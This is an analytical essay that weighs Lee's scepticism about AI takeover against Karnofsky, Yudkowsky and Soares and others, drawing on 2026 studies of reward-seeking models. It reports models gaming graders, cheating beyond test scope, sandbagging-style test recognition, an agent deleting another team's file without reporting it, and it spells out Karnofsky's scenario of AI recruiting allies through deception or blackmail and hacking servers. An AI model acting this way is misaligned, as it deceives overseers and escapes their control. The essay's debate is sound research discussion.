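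That is plausible as far as ability goes. But Turing's superiors had good reason to think he was on their side, and they could check his work by seeing whether the machine helped to produce readable German. An AI that recommended a merger or a defence policy might give a clear explanation that was false or left out the main drawback, and its listeners might not find out for years.

Cold Takes describes a judge who rates an AI's answers and is sometimes mistaken. An AI that always answers honestly loses marks whenever the judge is wrong, so it scores lower than one that works out what the judge will believe and says that. Over many rounds, this kind of training favours persuading the judge over telling the truth.

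Some evidence suggests that models don't always give a fair account of themselves. All five leading models cheated when Britain's AI Security Institute tested their hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counted a model as cheating when it went outside the permitted scope of a test or broke an explicit rule. When the testers asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misread the rules rather than lied, but someone who relied on their explanations would often have missed the problem.

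### Goals that nobody intended

The best objection to Lee's third argument is that AI systems could seek power even if they aren't greedy or ambitious by nature. Developers train a system by rewarding results, and it learns some aim that earned rewards in training, which may differ from what they wanted. If that aim is ambitious enough, the system will seek power because power would help achieve it, a tendency called instrumental convergence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, supports this view and adds that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, since training a system to be effective also tends to make it more driven.

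Researchers have now tested the first step, the claim that training can instil an unintended aim. This is hard to test because an AI that aims to help its users and one that aims for a high score behave identically whenever helping earns the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a capable model that read them in a prompt might recognise a test.

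Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models, which had no safety training, came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

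The later model could be honest, but whether it was depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. It also tended to follow the grader on matters as trivial as coding style. This tendency grew during training, while its responses to the wishes of users and developers changed comparatively little. When Højmark and colleagues tested a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86 points.

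This is strong evidence that an AI can acquire an aim that nobody intended and that has nothing human about it. It is weaker evidence about products on sale, which do go through safety training. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI safety testing company Gray Swan gave 20 such models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured how often each cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the other end of the range with 62.8 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

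The range gives Lee's argument some support. If three models from one company can differ so much, frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of making AI capable, and developers can presumably reduce it. But a low rate could also mean that a model has learned to detect when it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised such tests and chose the answer they predicted the testers wanted.

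Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, draws a much darker conclusion. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. Forbes Australia reported that month that he worries models are rewarded in training for high scores rather than for helping people, and are learning to game the grading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. He cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He was speaking as a private citizen, and his 10 percent estimate of takeover risk is a personal judgement. The experiments are much stronger evidence that models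 game their grading than that this would lead to a takeover.

That step depends on how far ahead an AI's goals extend. A model that only wants a high score on its current task has little reason to seek control of the world, although OpenAI's agents showed in July that even this goal can lead to days of organised hacking. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification, but their method can't tell the two apart. The second kind would be far more dangerous, because it would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect its other goal.

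Neither the o3 experiment nor Gray Swan's tests found a model pursuing a plan of its own over months. Karnofsky explains in Cold Takes that such a plan might arise because correcting an AI could itself lead it to plan further ahead. Punishing every theft that people discover might teach an AI not to steal, or it might teach the AI to steal only when nobody will ever find out, which requires thinking much further ahead. Until researchers can tell which lesson a model has learned, a falling rate of detected cheating fits both Lee's expectations and Karnofsky's.

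## Whether superior intelligence is enough to take power

In the essay on Hollywood plots, Lee says little about how a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity. He makes his main case that it couldn't in a 2014 Vox article, two 2023 newsletter essays and a 2025 book review. In all four he argues that gaining power takes much more than intelligence, and that an AI would start without most of the other things it needed.

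### The five reasons of 2014

Lee wrote the Vox article partly in answer to Bostrom. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises the Vox article's five reasons. One is that people never write down most of what they need to know to solve hard problems. An English speaker locked in a room with books about Chinese would never become fluent, because only conversation with Chinese speakers teaches shades of meaning and social conventions. Another is that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repairs. Robots that could do all this work would be so complex that they would need more robots to service them, and so on without end. Life avoided this problem by starting with the cell, a fairly simple unit that copies itself.

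Lee also doubted that scientists could copy a human brain in software, because small errors in modelling each neuron would compound, as they do in weather forecasts. He thought relationships mattered more than intellect for gaining power, and illustrated this with a picture of the five most recent American presidents. He expected intelligence to lose value as it became abundant, leaving land, energy and minerals as the most valuable resources.

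Later developments have weakened some of this argument. AI developers have come this far without copying a brain, and language models learned fluent Chinese mostly from text, though from far more text than a roomful of books. The chain of repair robots needn't be endless either. It would end with a robot that could repair others of its own model, as surgeons operate on other surgeons.

AI would still depend on people, because it runs on hardware that wears out. One reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) noted that replacing it takes some of the most complex machines ever built and the knowledge of tens of millions of people. An AI that killed those people would destroy its own supply of parts. But the reader thought it might still seek control, and would do better to keep people comfortable and working for it. AI's dependence on people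 therefore protects them better against extinction than against losing control.

### Resources and human helpers

In the first of the 2023 essays, Lee wrote that nobody can control the world without "manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth", and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. In the comments at Understanding AI, he rejected a comparison with the European conquest of North America. He wrote that Europeans weren't inherently smarter than the people they met but brought guns and diseases, and that without modern tools they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch.

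Karnofsky had already argued the opposite in detail in Cold Takes. He thinks AI systems no smarter than people could still win because there would be so many of them. He expects that one company could run several hundred million copies, more than 100 times as many as there are people in the American armed forces. He asks readers to imagine a comparable number of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though the attackers couldn't touch anything on Earth.

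He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to defeat humanity and will coordinate with one another. At first they would mostly behave well and recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later, while companies gave them more and more to run. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would see only human owners. From these bases the systems could earn money, develop weapons and build robots. Once a base had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today, and they might also be unsure how serious the threat was. AI systems elsewhere would join in once they had a real chance of winning, as people join a revolution.

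Lee had read this post, and wrote that he couldn't see how the systems would build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. In most of the developed world it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for. Workers with the right skills would realise they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a deserted Pacific island the AI would first have to build ports and airports, which might take years, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee conceded that a superintelligence might think of something he couldn't.

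This argument works well against an AI that has to raise an army in secret. Human allies could get planning approval for a front company, but they couldn't stop thousands of employees from talking. The argument works less well against the scenario Karnofsky considers most likely, in which people have already put AI in charge of robots, military drones and much of the economy. A factory that makes drones for a legitimate customer already has its permit and staff, and its employees would have nothing suspicious to report until the software stopped following instructions.

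One reader argued that people already take directions from software without question. Workers in an Amazon warehouse pack whatever the system tells them to, so a rogue AI that controlled it could have them ship anything. It could also use Google Maps to misdirect drivers and keep some people from reaching the polls. Lee welcomed the examples but couldn't see how traffic jams and consumer drones would lead to taking over the world. When the reader replied that political interference would be bad enough, Lee agreed that it was very possible but called it a very different claim from human extinction. He is right that the claims differ, but AI-risk writers also fear permanent disempowerment, and an AI could get much closer to that through political interference than through a robot army.

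### Experiments

Lee gives the physical obstacle more attention in the second essay, from late 2023. In the Understanding AI comments, he uses the example of a new rocket. A million AI systems, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could design one much sooner than a human team. But somebody would still have to build and test it, and AI could do little to speed that up.

A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a project needs *n* rounds of work, each with a design time *d* and a time *b* for building and testing. Then

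total time = *n* × (*d* + *b*)

If the rocket needs five rounds, each with one month of design and five months of building and testing, it takes 30 months. If AI cuts the design time to zero, it still takes 25. But if better designs also reduce the number of rounds from five to two, it takes only ten. In this illustration, intelligence can save time both by shortening design and by reducing the number of rounds, and Lee's example covers only the first, smaller saving.

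His critics focused on how many rounds of testing an AI would need. One argued that engineers can build a skyscraper successfully the first time, even with a new design, because they use records of earlier work and detailed simulations. An AI could draw on the same records, the critic said, and could still run some tests, as long as they were few and quick enough for it to outmanoeuvre people. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point on their book's website, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. Programmers experiment constantly because trying out a change takes almost no effort. Teams building space probes can't do that, so they take great care to get each probe right and pack as many experiments into it as possible.

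Lee answered that nobody will ever simulate a rocket launch atom by atom. Every simulation leaves things out, and engineers learn whether those omissions matter only by comparing the simulation with a real test. The rocket might also differ from its simulation because a supplier gave the wrong specifications for a part.

Both sides are partly right, because the number of tests needed depends on how well people already understand the field. Skyscraper designers can rely on more than a century of tall buildings, but a new kind of weapon or organism has no such record. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, thought the bioengineering in their scenarios might fail because the data don't exist or the simulations aren't accurate enough. The need for experiments is therefore a good reason to doubt a takeover within days using an unheard-of technology,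 but a much weaker reason to doubt one that uses technology people have already tested.

### Persuasion and political power

Lee also expects an AI to have trouble getting help from people. Much of what it would need to know is scattered across organisations, and some of it is tacit knowledge, which workers use but couldn't put into words. He thinks that if a stranger began asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would probably work out what was going on and tell employees to stop answering.

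He also rejects the idea that a superintelligence would have a "persuasiveness superpower". People are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and feel connected to them, and talking in person works better than a phone call or text. An AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone face to face.

A reader pointed out that large organisations still fall for phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone the victim already trusts and so does not need to earn that trust. Another reader observed that people already do remote jobs and could use their wages to hire others in cities they will never visit. An AI could do the same, and a person it hired to collect a parcel or rent a building would not need to be loyal to it or know its plan. An AI that has worked as someone's assistant for a year is also not a stranger to that person. Lee's argument is more convincing when applied to an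 AI openly recruiting thousands of people to help overthrow their own governments, which is what he had in mind in 2014.

In the 2025 review at Understanding AI, Lee notes that Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb and Turing helped break German codes during the Second World War, yet none of them gained significant political power. Their work instead strengthened Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Harry Truman. The scientists' ideas were useless until governments enriched uranium and intercepted messages on a huge scale, so leaders who were less intelligent than their scientists stayed in charge. Lee thinks the same is true of politics today, where Donald Trump's wealth and fame have mattered at least as much as raw intelligence.

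The example shows that brilliance doesn't automatically bring power. But Fermi and Turing weren't trying to take over, so it provides little evidence of how well Roosevelt and Churchill could have stopped them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the bomb project, did work against his employers. His superiors trusted him because his work was good, and he passed designs to the Soviet Union for years before anyone identified him. He didn't gain power either, but he changed the balance of power between states.

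### The charge of inconsistency

The 2025 review is also where Lee says most precisely which part of the AI-risk argument he rejects. He divides Yudkowsky and Soares's case into three claims:

1. People are on a path to building AI with superhuman intelligence.
2. Such systems will gain great power over the physical world.
3. Nobody knows how to ensure that they use this power for good.

Lee doesn't know when AI will surpass people, but he expects progress over the next decade to be fast enough that these questions deserve serious attention now. He thinks sceptics who consider superintelligence too distant to worry about are complacent. He also accepts that people won't be able to design models that predictably follow instructions. He considers the second claim the weakest.

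Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design living things for its own purposes. They point to trees as proof that self-replicating factories are possible, since a tree makes wood out of air and then makes more trees.

Lee thinks this contradicts the opening chapters of the same book, where Yudkowsky and Soares explain that engineers grow AI systems rather than crafting them. Training adjusts a model until it performs well, and nobody understands what goes on inside. They compare this to evolution, which gave peacocks long tails that make it harder to escape predators. If evolution ran again from a very similar start, they write, the result would be wildly different, and "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are." Lee likes this idea and applies it to the AI's own plans. If some grown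 systems are too complex for anyone to predict, he argues, living organisms surely are too, so a superintelligence would have to experiment on them like everyone else. He extends the argument to wars, elections and cultural change.

The charge succeeds against the week-long timetable, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call a wild guess. It is less successful against their conclusion, because people often make use of things they can't predict in detail. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing that DNA existed. AI companies likewise produce very capable models that they don't understand, though they can't guarantee that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. An AI modifying an organism might accept many failures as long as one version worked, while people trying to align a superintelligence might not survive a single failure. But an AI that failed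 repeatedly would also risk being discovered.

Unpredictability also counts against Lee's own forecast. If nobody can foresee how large social systems will develop, nobody can be confident that people will keep control of one with millions of capable AI agents.

### Chess and the difference between predicting and steering

AI-risk writers often illustrate the power of intelligence with chess, where a beginner can't guess how a grandmaster will win but can be sure of losing. Lee thinks chess is a poor model of the world. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a computer to look many moves ahead. They also start with equal forces, so even a small difference in skill can decide the game. Generals, by contrast, rarely know everything about the enemy, and a rogue AI would begin with almost nothing against governments and corporations that own nearly everything.

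A reader had attacked an earlier version of this argument in the Understanding AI comments. The reader pointed out that a typical chess position offers about 35 moves, which makes an exhaustive search impossible beyond the first few turns, so chess programs also rely on rough judgement. Computers can cope with hidden information too, the reader argued, since DeepMind's AlphaStar became better than almost all humans at StarCraft, a war game in which players can't see everything their opponent does. Another reader objected that in real life even the rules are unknown, and that nobody had expected Russia to get so bogged down in Ukraine.

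AlphaStar is a good answer to the point about hidden information. But it learned by playing against other versions of itself, and nobody can rehearse a real war that way. It also doesn't address the point about unequal resources, which is probably Lee's best reason for distrusting the analogy, since a grandmaster who starts with only a king and a pawn can lose to a careful amateur.

Other critics replied that an AI doesn't need to predict a complex system to steer it. A person balancing a broom on one palm can't predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but can keep it upright with small, quick movements. A comment on the 2025 review at Understanding AI gives the example of a tokamak, a machine that holds extremely hot gas in place for nuclear fusion. The gas is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but control systems that aren't very smart can contain it because they react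 quickly. Speed, accurate prediction and forceful intervention can partly replace one another. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that instability makes a system easier to control, since a small push in the right place has a large effect. Someone worried about hurricanes could try to disrupt one as it forms, or change insurance policy decades earlier so that fewer people lived on the coast.

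This is a real gap in Lee's argument, but an AI would still be short of resources. The tokamak's controller works because engineers have surrounded the gas with sensors and powerful magnets. An AI would need similar access to an economy or an army before its speed was much use. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also notes that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller benefits in chaotic systems, although finding good rules of thumb for them still takes skill.

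### Delay, small probabilities and Lee's remedy

Even if every obstacle slows an AI down, the delay may not stop it from taking power. Lee argued that advanced nanotechnology, machinery built on the scale of molecules, would take years to develop. In response, a reader asked him to imagine a CIA analyst who discovers a Russian plan to invade the United States. The analyst wouldn't tell the president to relax because the Russians needed several years to build the factories. Extra years help only if people notice the danger and use the time. Lee expects them to notice. Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but points out that governments often see signs of a revolution and still fail to prevent it.

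The same reader argued that even a small risk would justify action. A 1 percent chance of killing all of the world's roughly eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. NASA's monitoring system lists asteroids with as little as a 0.00001 percent chance of hitting the Earth in the next century, which is 100,000 times smaller than 1 percent. The comparison justifies spending more on studying the risk, but it doesn't by itself justify halting AI development, because tracking an asteroid costs very little, while a halt would mean giving up medical and economic benefits. The 1 percent is also an assumption, and the obstacles Lee describes are reasons to choose a lower number. But Mowshowitz, answering another sceptic, Gary Marcus, rejected the idea that a takeover needs a long chain of unlikely successes, arguing that a capable AI would have backup plans.

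Lee's remedy is to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure. In a 2023 reply at Understanding AI, he agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. But he thought they should withhold control rather than try to prevent the creation of hostile AI. He admitted that they might lack the foresight and discipline to do that.

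One reader thought this conceded more than Lee realised, and was like telling someone nervous about driving to avoid cars altogether. Keeping AI out of the physical world would sacrifice a lot of productivity, the reader argued, whereas alignment, if it worked, would let people enjoy the benefits safely. The objection exaggerates what Lee proposed, since a ban on AI control of missiles and power grids would still allow it to run most warehouses. It also assumes that people can reliably align AI. If they can't, as Lee accepted in 2025, then only his remedy is available of the two.

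One reader suggested that only an on-site operator should be able to control a repair robot. Another replied that this would be hard to enforce because inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, and that governments might instead have to ban robots with human-level dexterity, at huge economic cost. Mowshowitz expects people to put AI in charge without any push from the AI.

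### Where failure is cheap

Like Lee, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate intelligence from power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour limits on what AI systems can control. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when a technology improves quickly. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, since owners had to reorganise their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

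Slow adoption limits how much power people hand over voluntarily, but it offers less protection against a system that breaks in. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. AI systems have also found proofs of major mathematical results within days.

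Fast feedback helps to explain why AI has improved so quickly at hacking and mathematics. Software can check a formal proof quickly, and an intruder soon learns whether an attack has worked, so a system can fail thousands of times with little loss and keep only what succeeds. Laboratory work is slower because cells take time to grow. A factory owner may wait months for a machine and then find that it doesn't fit the process. Politics is slower still, since nobody can rerun an election, and a failed attempt to seize power puts everyone on guard. The results of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that AI will soon be as good at biology, manufacturing or government as it is at mathematics.

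But hacking could give an AI some of the resources that Lee says it would lack. Karnofsky describes a single AI that breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruits some human allies and uses the money it makes to rent more computers. That plan needs no new technology or robot factory, and the Security Institute's result makes its first step much more plausible. The later steps still involve banks, landlords and hired people, any of whom might become suspicious. An AI could also take over machines that people have already built and tested, avoiding the delays in Lee's rocket example. What it could do with them would depend on how many weapons, factories and power stations people had connected to networks it could reach.
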